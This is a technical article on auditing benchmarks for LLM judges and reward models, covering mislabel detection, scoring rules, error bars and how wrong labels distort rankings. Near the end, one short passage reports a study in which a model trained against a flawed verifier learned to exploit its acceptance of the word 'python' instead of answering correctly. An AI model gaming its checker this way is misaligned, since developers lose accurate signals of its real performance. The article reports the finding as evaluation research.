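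Estimating all four item parameters and looking for low ceilings is a poor way to rank items. Of the 19,164 items in the analysis, 12,357 got a ceiling above 0.999, so their ceilings can't tell them apart. One mislabelled item got a ceiling of 0.73 because the fitting procedure had converged on a poor solution.

Land and Bikel instead estimated each model's ability first, mainly from items on which better models did better. They then fitted a curve to each item twice, first with the ceiling fixed at 1, so that the curve could only rise with ability or stay flat, and then with the ceiling fixed at 0, so that it could only fall or stay flat. An item's score is its average log-likelihood per model under the second fit minus that under the first. They flagged items with positive scores.

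For example, suppose 5 of 10 weak models agree with a label but only 1 of 10 strong models does. A falling curve can match both rates, with an average log-likelihood of −0.51. A rising curve fits best when it stays flat at the overall rate of 30%, which gives −0.61. The score is about 0.10, so the method flags the item. The hawk pair scored 0.25.

The method flagged 874 items. To check the flags, Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 read the arguments of strong models on both sides and decide whether each label was wrong, right or a matter of opinion. With the matters of opinion left out, GPT-5.4 judged the labels wrong for 95% of the 200 highest-scoring items. A much simpler method, which ranks items by how many of the ten strongest models reject the label, reached 91.5%.

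Land and Bikel removed two groups of items before fitting the curves. In 137 items, the models' most common answer was invalid or tied with another. In another 1,685, every model except the reward models gave the same answer, usually the one labelled correct, but on 27 of these they all disagreed with the label. Land and Bikel read all 27 and judged 22 to be mislabelled and 5 to be matters of opinion.

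#### Rates by construction rule

The share of flagged items varies greatly with the way the builders made the labels.

| Part of the test set | Where the label comes from | Items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard chat | Inserted errors, with a short correct response and a long incorrect one | 112 of 349 (32%) |
| RewardBench 2, instruction following | Constraint functions | 23 of 112 (21%) |
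| JudgeBench, knowledge | MMLU-Pro's answer key | 14 of 97 (14%) |
| RM-Bench, hard code | Unit tests | 69 of 576 (12%) |
| RewardBench 2, factuality | Agreement between two models | 37 of 380 (10%) |
| JudgeBench, maths | LiveBench's answer key | 3 of 41 (7%) |
| JudgeBench, reasoning | LiveBench's answer key | 3 of 66 (5%) |
| JudgeBench, coding | LiveCodeBench's tests | 1 of 37 (3%) |
| RM-Bench, hard maths | MATH's answer key | 35 of 1,385 (3%) |
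| RewardBench, reasoning | Bugs inserted by hand and human marks on maths steps | 4 of 1,120 (under 1%) |

These rates count labels suspected of being wrong, so the true error rates may be higher or lower. The order of the last three JudgeBench rows isn't meaningful, since one more flag in coding would make its rate equal to that of reasoning. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. Several of the highest rates come from rules that reward something other than a better response, such as meeting a word count.

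JudgeBench's knowledge pairs are the most worrying for anyone who builds pairs from a published key. The share flagged, 14%, is about twice the estimated error rate of MMLU, as you would expect if selection raises the proportion of wrong keys. But the two figures measure different things, and not every flagged pair has a wrong key. Of the three knowledge items that Land and Bikel describe in detail, only the hawk problem has a plainly wrong key. They class the virus question as a matter of opinion, along with a public relations question that depends on a list in an unnamed textbook.

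#### The missing JudgeBench pairs

JudgeBench's main set has 350 pairs, but the audit begins with only 249: 102 on knowledge, 66 on reasoning, 44 on maths and 37 on coding. Land and Bikel give no reason for leaving out the other 101. They describe removing two groups of pairs, but those eight pairs came out of the 249, leaving 241.

The audit also leaves out questions from other sets. For example, it includes 380 of the 475 factual questions in RewardBench 2 and 149 of its 183 maths questions. Pair number 83 appears in a reasoning group of 66, so the auditors probably numbered a fuller list and then dropped some pairs. The rates above cover about two thirds of JudgeBench, and the rates for the omitted pairs may be higher or lower.

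### How far to trust a flag

GPT-5.4 supplied the labels behind the 95% figure and was also one of the 114 models. Removing it from that group left the ranking almost unchanged, so its own votes didn't produce the result. But it may still share mistakes with the other models. Land and Bikel themselves read every item outside GPQA with a score above 0.05, and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes upheld the existing label when the item was a matter of opinion.

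GPQA shows how a correct label can be flagged. The audit used its Diamond subset, which includes only questions that two independent experts answered correctly. The method still flagged 6 of 165 items (4%). Land and Bikel suggest that weak models guess on these questions while strong models converge on the same plausible wrong option, which produces the same pattern of votes as a wrong label. They couldn't judge graduate-level science themselves, so they assumed all the GPQA keys were right, and some of the six may be real errors. Either way, a flag alone is a reason to review an item's label but not to change it.

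Flags also miss many faults. By GPT-5.4's labels, 81% of the flagged items were wrong or a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. That comes to about 710 faulty items among the flagged and roughly 550 among the 18,300 or so unflagged, so the method found only a little over half of them. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tested other warning signs on 373 MMLU questions. Experts had marked nine of the questions as flawed, and each sign found between two and four of those nine.

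#### People reviewing JudgeBench

Strong judges now disagree with so few JudgeBench labels that a person can read every case. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) report in *JEV-as-a-Judge* that GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 each score 93.1%, disagreeing with the label on 24 of the 350 pairs. A member of their team reviewed every pair where GPT-6 or JEV, a much cheaper judge, disagreed with the label, without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts.

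Both judges disagreed with the label on 15 of the pairs. The reviewer agreed with the label on four of these and with the judges on one, and couldn't decide on the other ten. By contrast, in HaluEval, a set that tests whether answers match a supplied text, both judges disagreed with the label on 26 answers, and the text didn't support 24 of those labels.

Shared disagreement with a label was therefore strong evidence of an error in HaluEval, but much weaker evidence in JudgeBench. The reviewer's task was also easier in HaluEval, where it meant checking an answer against a short text, while many JudgeBench problems are hard for anyone outside the field. The ten undecided pairs may still be flawed, since a reviewer is right not to choose when both responses are wrong, as in the hawk pair.

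#### A reward model that agreed with the flagged labels

Wrong labels can also reveal that a judge has seen the test. On the preference sets, the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the labels that Land and Bikel flagged, compared with 38% for its peers. Low agreement is normal because the method flags labels that strong models reject, so a judge that assesses the responses has little reason to agree with most of them.

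The model's training data may have included some of the test items, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to these test sets. It was trained on 40 million preference pairs, many from public sources that overlap with those of the test sets. The developers haven't released this data, so Land and Bikel couldn't check. The model may also have learned the same habits as the labellers, such as favouring any response that sticks to the topic.

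Builders can use confirmed wrong labels to test a judge. If an audit confirms 20 reversed labels, a judge that is right 90% of the time on such questions should agree with about two of them. Agreement with 15 would need an explanation.

### An audit procedure

1. **Trace each item to its original source.** Save the source dataset's identifier for every question, then compare the wording, options and key with the first published version. If there are too many to check, start with the questions that models find hardest. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, did this for exam questions that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of one exam and none in the other two exams it checked. The remaining questions were hard, or relied on an image or on another question.

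2. **Collect disagreements among strong models.** Show each pair to models from several developers, and rank the pairs by how many of the strongest models reject the label. The curve-fitting method is worth the trouble only with a large group of models. When Land and Bikel cut theirs from 114 to 15, precision in the top 100 fell from 98% to 85%, about the same as for a simple count. With seven models, the simple count did slightly better. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, which uses a related method, recommends 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. Experts confirmed up to 84% of its top 50 flags, depending on the test set.

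3. **Have a person solve the flagged questions before seeing the key.** A model can write a first opinion to save time. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), five copies of a model audited 1,047 medical calculations, and at least four of the five found fault with 279 of them (26.6%). Physicians agreed with the model in all seven of the cases they reviewed at that stage, which is encouraging but a very small sample. Without an expert, a flag should stay a flag. *From Small to Large* (2026) lists 107 medical questions that all twelve of its models missed, including one that refers to a missing figure. No clinician had reviewed them, so the paper says only that they need review.

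4. **Allow three verdicts: sound, wrong and uncertain.** HLE-Verified, a corrected version of Humanity's Last Exam, sorts its questions in a similar way, according to *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026). Drop the uncertain pairs from the main score but keep them in a separate file. Don't drop a pair only because strong models reject its label, since this would also remove sound questions that those models get wrong and make the test too kind to them.

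5. **Mark the responses again with the corrected key.** Swapping the two labels isn't enough. In the hawk pair, this would make 202.7 m the "correct" answer. A builder who has kept all the generator's responses can run the verifier on them again and may find a new pair. Otherwise the question has to go. In sets such as PPE and RM-Bench, which make several pairs from each question, all of them need the same correction.

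6. **Read a random sample of the unflagged pairs.** *Jais 3* notes that its audit can't detect defects in questions that all the chosen models answer "correctly", and every method based on disagreement has this weakness. Suppose a set has 1,000 pairs, 80 of them flagged, and a reader finds 3 wrong labels in a random 150 of the other 920. The best estimate is that 2% of the unflagged pairs, or about 18, have wrong labels. With a sample this small, the true number could be anywhere from about 4 to 53. If the reader finds no errors in n pairs, the rate is probably below 3/n, so 150 clean pairs would put it below 2%.

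7. **Publish corrections under a new version number.** List each changed item with its old label, its new label and the reason, and keep the old version available so that people can still reproduce earlier scores. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, shows why the version matters. Version 1.1 counted 5.5% of answers as wrong even when the model had the relevant policy in front of it. Many of these were right answers in different words, such as "the entire limb" where the key had "entire_limb". In version 1.4.1, after its builders had fixed the affected items, the figure was 2.4%, although they had also added newer models by then.

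8. **Report wrong keys to the source dataset's maintainers.** JudgeBench and PPE both draw on MMLU-Pro, so one bad key can affect both. The builder should also repeat the audit when stronger models appear, because they may expose errors that the earlier ones shared.

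## Computing a judge's accuracy and its uncertainty

After the audit, the judge reads each pair twice, once in each order, and the builder has to turn the two verdicts into one score. This is simple if the judge must choose one response, but some judges can also declare a tie. JudgeBench (Tan et al.) uses the following rule.

| One order | Other order | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the correct response | Picks the correct response | 1 |
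| Picks the correct response | Tie | 1 |
| Picks the correct response | Picks the incorrect response | 0 |
| Tie | Tie | 0 |
| Picks the incorrect response | Tie, or picks the incorrect response | 0 |

The second row makes the rule slightly more lenient than strict two-order accuracy. The third row, a contradiction, scores zero because the judge was either guessing or choosing by the order of the responses.

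### What guessing scores

A judge that always picks the first response changes its answer whenever the order is swapped, so it scores 0%. A judge that picks at random each time is right in both orders 25% of the time. A judge that picks one response at random per pair and keeps that choice in both orders scores 50%. A judge that can also declare ties, and picks at random among the three verdicts, scores 1/9 + 2/9 = 33%.

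A 50% baseline is right only for guesses that ignore the order of the responses. Tan and colleagues use it as the baseline for random guessing, and report that most fine-tuned judges (models with extra training in judging) score well below it. The table compares five of these judges with the three simple rules.

| Judge or rule | Correct | Contradictory | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coin toss per pair | 50% | 0% | 50% |
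| A coin toss in each order | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Always the first response | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Skywork critic, 8B | 53.4% | 18.9% | 27.7% |
| Prometheus2-8x7b | 40.3% | 40.0% | 19.7% |
| AutoJ | 36.6% | 43.7% | 19.7% |
| JudgeLM-7B | 25.1% | 59.7% | 15.1% |
| PandaLM | 13.1% | 29.1% | 57.7% |

The remainder consists mainly of pairs on which the judge picked the incorrect response in both orders or, for PandaLM, declared ties. A judge with no ability should be wrong in both orders about as often as it is right in both. AutoJ was right in both orders on 128 pairs, and its remainder is 69. Its 33 ties could shift these counts but not reverse them. So AutoJ can tell correct responses from incorrect ones to some extent, although its score is far below 50%.

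The lowest scores come mostly from judges declaring ties or choosing whichever response came first, rather than from preferring wrong answers. PandaLM declared a tie in 479 of its 700 verdicts. It could also process only 2,048 tokens at a time, so Tan and colleagues had to cut off the beginnings of long responses. With a simple prompt, Mistral-7B-Instruct chose the first response 624 times out of 700 and scored 7.4%. With a more elaborate prompt, it declared 618 ties and scored 6.6%.

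The choice of baseline also affects how to interpret scores above 50%. GPT-4o scored 56.6% on JudgeBench. Suppose it recognised the correct response in some pairs and guessed on the rest. If it guessed separately in each order, it recognised the correct response in about 42% of pairs, because 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.25 ≈ 0.566. If each guess picked the same response in both orders, it recognised the correct response in only about 13%. The share of contradictory verdicts helps distinguish these cases, so it is worth publishing with the score.

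Reward models have an advantage under this rule because they score each response separately, so the order of the responses can't change the verdict, and random scoring gets 50%. Tan and colleagues report 62.3% for an 8B Skywork reward model and 53.4% for the 8B Skywork critic in the table, which is built on the same Llama model. The critic was right in one order on each of its contradictory pairs, so its average accuracy in a single order was 53.4 + 18.9/2 = 62.9%, and the nine-point gap between the two models comes entirely from the scoring rule.

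### Choosing a measure

Two-order accuracy is a good default for pairs, but other measures suit other uses of a judge.

| Measure | What it shows | Score for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Two-order accuracy | How often the judge finds the correct response whatever the order | 25% to 50% |
| Single-order accuracy | How often it is right when it sees a pair once | 50% |
| Sensitivity and specificity | How often it accepts correct responses and rejects incorrect ones | The two add up to 100% |
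| Area under the ROC curve | How well its scores separate correct from incorrect responses | 0.5 |
| Best-of-K accuracy | How often its favourite among K responses is correct | The generator's accuracy |
| Cohen's kappa | How far its agreement with the labels exceeds chance | 0 |

**Single-order accuracy** is the right measure if the judge will see each pair only once in practice. The order has to be random. The original RewardBench data always listed the correct response first, so a judge shown the pairs that way could score 100% by always choosing the first response. Norman and colleagues randomised the order to prevent this. Repeating the test in the same order doesn't reveal whether a judge favours one position. In their study, Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated its verdicts, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992, but on MT-Bench its choices between the first and second response were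 19 points from an even split.

**Sensitivity and specificity** apply when the judge marks responses one at a time. Sensitivity is the share of correct responses it accepts, and specificity is the share of incorrect responses it rejects. A single accuracy figure can hide a large difference between them. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes 14 models that checked feedback on 366 faulty school programs. The models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. If 90% of the feedback in a set is valid, a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would be 88.9% accurate, slightly worse than a judge that accepts everything. Response pairs provide equal numbers of valid and invalid items, and on such a set the same judge would be 60.5% accurate.

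The two rates also make it possible to correct a score that the judge gives to another model. If a share θ of that model's responses is correct, the judge will on average accept

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for θ gives the correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

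For example, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 will accept 60% of the responses from a model that is right half the time, and the formula recovers the 50%. The share of correct responses can differ between the labelled set and the new one, but the judge's two error rates must stay the same, which is doubtful if the labelled set contains only hard questions and the new one doesn't.

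**The area under the ROC curve** is useful for judges that give scores, because it doesn't depend on a particular threshold for accepting a response. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. The result depends on whether the two responses can come from different questions. For example, if the correct and incorrect responses score 9 and 8 on one question, and 3 and 2 on another, the judge ranks the pair on each question correctly. If responses from different questions are also compared, it ranks only three of the four possible pairs correctly, because the correct response with 3 scores below the incorrect one with 8. Frick and colleagues rescale the scores on each question to run from 0 to 1 before calculating the area, which removes most of this effect. The original scores are better for someone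 who plans to apply one threshold to every question.

**Best-of-K accuracy** matches a common use of reward models, picking one response from many. Frick and colleagues plot it for every K from 1 to 32. It can be poor even when accuracy on pairs is excellent. Suppose a question has 16 correct and 16 incorrect responses, and the reward model ranks one incorrect response at the top and the other 15 at the bottom. It gets 94% of the possible pairs right, but its choice from all 32 is wrong. A larger set is more likely to include a correct response, but also more likely to include an incorrect one that the reward model overrates. On PPE's code questions, the accuracy of many reward models eventually fell as K rose.

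**Cohen's kappa** corrects for chance agreement. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

When the judge has to choose one response and the correct response comes first in half the trials, the agreement expected by chance (pₑ) is 0.5, however often the judge picks the first response. Kappa is then 2 × accuracy − 1, so ranking judges by kappa gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

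In the results of Norman and colleagues, however, kappa reverses the order of two judges. On JudgeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro has higher raw agreement than Claude Opus 4.6 (0.964 to 0.956) but lower kappa (0.841 to 0.875). The most likely reason is that raw agreement leaves out the judges' ties, while kappa counts them as disagreements. Ties on about 5% of pairs for Gemini and 2% for Claude would produce these figures. On MT-Bench, kappa is 34 to 41 points lower than raw agreement. The paper attributes this gap to chance, but ties may explain much of it. At the paper's assumed chance rate of one third, a raw agreement of 0.85 would give a kappa of 0.78, but the paper reports about 0.48.

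Kappa is also hard to interpret when most of the labels are the same. If 95 of 100 responses are labeled acceptable and the judge also accepts 95, agreeing with the labels on 92 of the 100, kappa is only 0.16. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out for this reason and reports raw agreement with two alternatives that are less sensitive to skewed labels. For verified pairs, accuracy with a stated baseline is easier to understand and loses no information.

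### The margin of error

A test contains only some of the questions that a builder could have used, and another selection would give a different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger supply. If each pair scores 0 or 1, the standard error of an accuracy p on n independent pairs is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n),

and the 95% confidence interval is p ± 1.96 × SE. The next table gives the margins for JudgeBench and its four parts, in percentage points.

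| Part of JudgeBench | Pairs | Margin at 50% accuracy | Margin at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 350 | ±5.2 | ±3.1 |
| Knowledge | 154 | ±7.9 | ±4.7 |
| Reasoning | 98 | ±9.9 | ±5.9 |
| Maths | 56 | ±13.1 | ±7.9 |
| Coding | 42 | ±15.1 | ±9.1 |

Showing each pair in both orders produces 700 verdicts, but n is still 350. The formula fails when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. The model o3-mini got all 42 coding pairs right at its highest reasoning setting, so the formula would give a margin of zero. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 92% to 100%.

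Repeating the test with the same judge reduces the error from randomness in its verdicts, but not the error from the choice of questions. In an example by Miller, a second run cuts the variance by a third, and further runs can cut it by at most two thirds in total. He advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores, because this can change the accuracy being measured.

#### The check with 770 pairs

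When Tan and colleagues expanded JudgeBench's knowledge part to 770 pairs, the ranking of the six judges didn't change.

| Judge | 154 pairs | 770 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3% | 63.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51.3% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 46.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.1% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.3% | 40.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 35.1% | 39.4% |

The changes are all within the margin of error for 154 pairs. But the ranking stayed the same partly by luck, because Llama 3.1 70B led GPT-4o by only one pair in the smaller set, compared with 47 in the larger one.

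It isn't clear how independent the extra pairs were. GPT-4o had given mixed results on only 347 of the 1,400 knowledge questions, so Tan and colleagues must have used more questions or taken several pairs from each. If they took five pairs from each of the original 154 questions, the check shows that the choice of responses made little difference, but it gives much less evidence about the choice of questions.

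#### Several pairs from one question

Pairs from the same question aren't independent, because a judge that can answer the question will probably get all of them right, and because the pairs may share a response. If each question supplies m pairs and the correlation between their scores is ρ, the variance of the accuracy estimate is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what the formula for independent pairs gives.

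PPE has five pairs for each of its 2,555 questions. At 50% accuracy, the margin is ±0.9 points if a judge's results on a question's five pairs are unrelated, ±1.5 if their correlation is 0.5, and ±1.9 if they are always the same, because the extra pairs then add no information. The true margin may be wider, because PPE's four generators drew questions from the same datasets, and some questions probably appear more than once.

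When the number of pairs per question varies, a clustered standard error deals with the problem:

SE = (1/n) × √(Σ (total deviation for each question)²).

Here a pair's deviation is its score minus the average score, and the sum runs over questions. Adding the deviations within each question before squaring accounts for results that rise or fall together. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the simple one.

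Another method is to repeatedly draw a random sample of whole questions, with replacement, and recalculate the accuracy each time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with groups of paraphrased questions. It also cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small, which means the true ones would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

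#### Comparing two judges

Two judges that read the same pairs tend to find the same ones hard, so comparing their separate confidence intervals wastes information. It is better to count the pairs on which only one judge was right. If only the first judge was right on x pairs and only the second on y, the difference in accuracy is (x − y)/n, and its standard error is

√(x + y − (x − y)²/n) / n.

Suppose one judge scores 80% and another 76% on the same 350 pairs, a difference of 14 pairs. Treating the scores as independent gives a margin of error of ±6.1 points on the difference, so the 4-point gap could easily be chance. If the first judge alone was right on 24 pairs and the second alone on 10, the margin is ±3.2 points and the difference is probably real. If those counts are 49 and 35, the margin is ±5.1 points and the result is inconclusive. Both cases produce the same overall scores, which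 is a good reason to publish each judge's verdict on every pair.

By the same reasoning, the number of pairs a builder needs depends on how often exactly one of the two judges is right. For an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference in accuracy, the builder needs about 870 independent pairs if this happens on 10% of them, and about 2,100 if it happens on 24%.

### What wrong labels do to the score

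A larger set reduces the margin of error but not the effect of wrong labels. Let e be the share of pairs with wrong labels, a the judge's accuracy on the sound pairs, and b the share of wrong labels that it agrees with. Then

observed accuracy = (1 − e)a + eb.

If a fraction e of the labels are wrong, a perfect judge scores only 1 − e, because it disagrees with every wrong label. In this example, 10% of the labels are wrong, so a perfect judge scores 90%. Agreeing with wrong labels raises a judge's score, so a worse judge can score higher than a better one.

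| | Accuracy on sound pairs (a) | Agreement with wrong labels (b) | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.05 = **88.7%** |
| Judge 2 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.9 × 0.93 + 0.1 × 0.78 = **91.5%** |

Judge 1 is five points better on the sound pairs but almost three points worse on the test. With 10,000 pairs, the margins would be about ±0.6 points, and the wrong ranking would look certain. An agreement rate of 0.78 is plausible, since one Skywork reward model agreed at that rate with the labels that Land and Bikel flagged in preference sets.

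The ranking reverses when

e > (a₁ − a₂) / ((a₁ − a₂) + (b₂ − b₁)),

which is 0.05/0.78, or about 6.4%, in this example. If the two judges were equally accurate on the sound pairs, any wrong labels at all would put Judge 2 ahead.

Wrong labels are less harmful when they are unrelated to the judges' habits. Suppose that every wrong label is the reverse of the correct one and that each judge is as accurate on those pairs as on the others, so that b = 1 − a. The two judges then score 88.4% and 84.4%. The gap shrinks from five points to four, but the better judge still scores higher.

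If nobody has measured b, a builder can only give a range for a judge's accuracy on sound pairs. Since b lies between 0 and 1, that accuracy lies between (observed − e)/(1 − e) and observed/(1 − e), and can't exceed 1. With 10% wrong labels, the range is 87% to 99% for Judge 1 and 91% to 100% for Judge 2. These ranges overlap too much to show which judge is better. The builder can find out with the least work by auditing the pairs on which the two judges disagree, because the other pairs don't affect the difference between their scores.

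Evidence from older test sets suggests the danger is real but depends on the error rate. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, corrected the labels in ImageNet and in CIFAR-10, another set of images, and found that the overall rankings of models didn't change. On the mislabelled images alone, however, larger models gave the original wrong label more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected label less often. On corrected labels, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of originally mislabelled images rose by 6%. The larger models had apparently learned the systematic mistakes in the labels. A judge could do the same if its training labels came from the same process as the test's.

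### Why training tolerates more wrong labels

Developers also use verifiers to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem many times, and training raises the probability of the attempts that the verifier accepts. Random errors by the verifier do less damage here.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write code and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of attempts. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the model's final score stayed within one point of its score after training with no reversals. At 30%, it was about two points lower. The experiments were small, and the 95% interval for the difference at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

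Random errors partly cancel out over many training updates. If the verifier reverses a share p of the groups, the average update is still in the right direction but 1 − 2p times as strong, or 60% at p = 0.2. Plesner and colleagues also used the correct test results to measure the trained model. In a test of judges, however, wrong labels directly affect the judge's score.

A wrong answer key is worse than a random reversal because it is wrong every time the problem comes up. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that accuracy fell by 1.5% when 10% of the maths keys were wrong and by 9.8% when all of them were. Some earlier results had looked better partly because at least 16% of the supposedly wrong keys were right. On a task of writing database queries, training on the original human labels gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy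 than training on corrected ones, but 62% of the original labels were faulty. By contrast, *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that, in most settings, training with up to 30% wrong keys gave results close to training with correct keys.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) reports that a model can keep learning despite random verifier errors as long as the verifier accepts correct responses more often than incorrect ones. Meeting this condition doesn't protect against errors that the model can learn to exploit. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which the verifier accepted incorrect responses to arithmetic problems if they contained the word "python". The model's accuracy was 0.6% after training with this verifier, compared with 85.6% after clean training.

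## What a judge's score predicts

Developers can check answers to the questions in verified pairs without a judge, so a judge's score on these pairs is useful mainly for predicting how it will perform in other uses. The score may predict how well a reward model trains other models, how well a judge evaluates newer responses, or how well it assesses answers to questions that have no answer key.

### JudgeBench scores since 2024

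On JudgeBench, models that reason at length before answering soon did much better than GPT-4o.

| Judge | Released | Two-order accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 56.6% | Tan and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 64.3% | Tan and colleagues |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 75.4% | Tan and colleagues |
| o3-mini, high effort | January 2025 | 80.9% | Tan and colleagues |
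| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 86.8% | Li and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 68.3% | Li and colleagues |

The same model judges better when it reasons more. Tan and colleagues found that o3-mini scored 70.6% at low reasoning effort, ten points less than at high effort. A difference in reasoning probably also explains the last row, because Gemini 2.5 Pro always reasons before it answers, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 does so only on request. Li and colleagues asked their judges only for a verdict and a brief rationale.

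Most of the newest scores are above 90%, but they come from different procedures. In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues collected one verdict per pair, left out ties, and switched off built-in reasoning in several models. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with 96.4% of the labels, Claude Opus 4.6 with 95.6%, and GPT-5.4, with its reasoning off, with 81.2%. GPT-4o got 66.7% under these rules, ten points more than in the table, so these scores aren't comparable with the table's. Counting ties as errors would put Gemini at about 92% and Claude at about 94%. GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 later scored 93.1% in *JEV-as-a-Judge*.

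Judges with these scores have little room to improve, and label errors make a lead of a point or two between them meaningless. Land and Bikel flagged the labels of 21 of the 241 JudgeBench pairs they analysed. If all 21 were wrong and the pairs they didn't analyse had the same error rate, a judge that made no mistakes would score about 91%, slightly less than the best judges now get. So either some of the flagged labels are right, or the best judges agree with some wrong ones. GPT-6 disagreed with 24 labels, but *JEV-as-a-Judge* settled too few of these cases to narrow its number of real mistakes beyond a range of 4 to 23 (1% to 7% of the set).

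Other sets still separate strong judges. One is JudgeBench-Pro, the 1,178 rewritten JudgeBench pairs that Lai and colleagues kept because they fooled a strong judge. Li and colleagues ran seven judges on both sets. The judges ranked in the same order by two-order accuracy, but the size of the drop was much less predictable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were two points apart on JudgeBench (68.3% and 66.4%) but 19 points apart on JudgeBench-Pro (34.5% and 15.6%). Low scores are expected on pairs selected this way, but a buyer choosing between these two judges would learn almost nothing from the original set.

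*RankJudge* tests judges on whole conversations, and its scores for 21 recent judges span nearly 1,200 Elo points. On the usual Elo scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a 1,200-point lead multiplies them by a thousand. Rewriting the prompt for a mid-ranked judge didn't make that judge competitive with the best ones at the same price.

*AgentJudgeBench* has 3,808 tasks in which an AI agent has to call software tools in the right order. On the hard tasks, every judge without a reference answer scored between 77% and 82%, regardless of its size. *AgentJudgeBench* interprets this as a limit on the judges, which may be right, but wrong or debatable labels would also cap large and small models at the same level.

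### Solving the problem and judging the answers

A judge that can solve a problem may only need to check which response matches its own answer. Tan and colleagues compared solving and judging ability in four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to see how closely the two are related.

| Model | Maths: solves | Maths: judges | Coding: solves | Coding: judges | All: solves | All: judges |
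|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 59.5% | 54.6% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7% | 66.1% | 88.1% | 64.3% | 64.6% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63.3% | 69.6% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 57.7% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% | 40.3% | 47.1% |

The overall figures are close, and Tan and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are highly correlated. Four models are too few to establish much of a correlation, but the closeness is still informative because judging should be easier, since the judge only has to choose between two responses.

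Suppose GPT-4o judged each pair by working out its own answer to the problem, got the same answer in both orders, and picked the response that matched. It would be right on the 54.6% of problems it solves correctly. On the rest, it would pick the incorrect response if that response made the same mistake, and otherwise guess. Its score would be between 54.6%, if it always made the same mistake, and 77.3%, if it always guessed and made the same choice in both orders. Its actual score of 56.6% is near the bottom of that range, which is plausible because GPT-4o wrote the responses and would tend to repeat their mistakes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't write them, but its score is also at the bottom of its range, so it probably didn't use all of its ability to solve the problems when judging.

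Matching fails on the coding pairs. Every model judged code worse than it wrote it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy as a judge was about chance in each order. A judge that works out that the answer is 47 can pick the response that gives 47, but writing a working program doesn't show which of two other programs works. Coding pairs are therefore a better test of a judge's ability to find faults in someone else's work, at least when the judge can't run the code.

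Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, tested models on individual questions from PPE and found that they misjudged between 14.9% and 35.2% of the pairs whose questions they had answered correctly. A coin toss would misjudge 50%, so being able to solve the problem helped the weakest of these models only modestly. When the prompt included the correct answer, all the models judged about 95% of pairs correctly. Most of their errors on these questions therefore came from not having the correct answer available while judging.

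Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to a loss of problem-solving ability when a model switches from answering to evaluating. Luck may also explain some of it. A model that solves a hard question once may have been lucky, particularly on multiple choice, and could fail the same question on another attempt in either role. Having the model solve each question several times would show how much of the gap is due to luck.

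Telling the judge to solve the problem first seems to help. GPT-4o scored 50.9% on JudgeBench with a prompt that asked only for a verdict and 56.6% with one that first asked for its own answer, though the prompts also differed in other ways. Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve each problem before judging, and rewarded both the solution and the verdict. Its accuracy on PPE's verified pairs rose from 56.7% to 65.5%. This training narrowed the gap between solving and judging more than twice as much as rewarding the verdict alone did.

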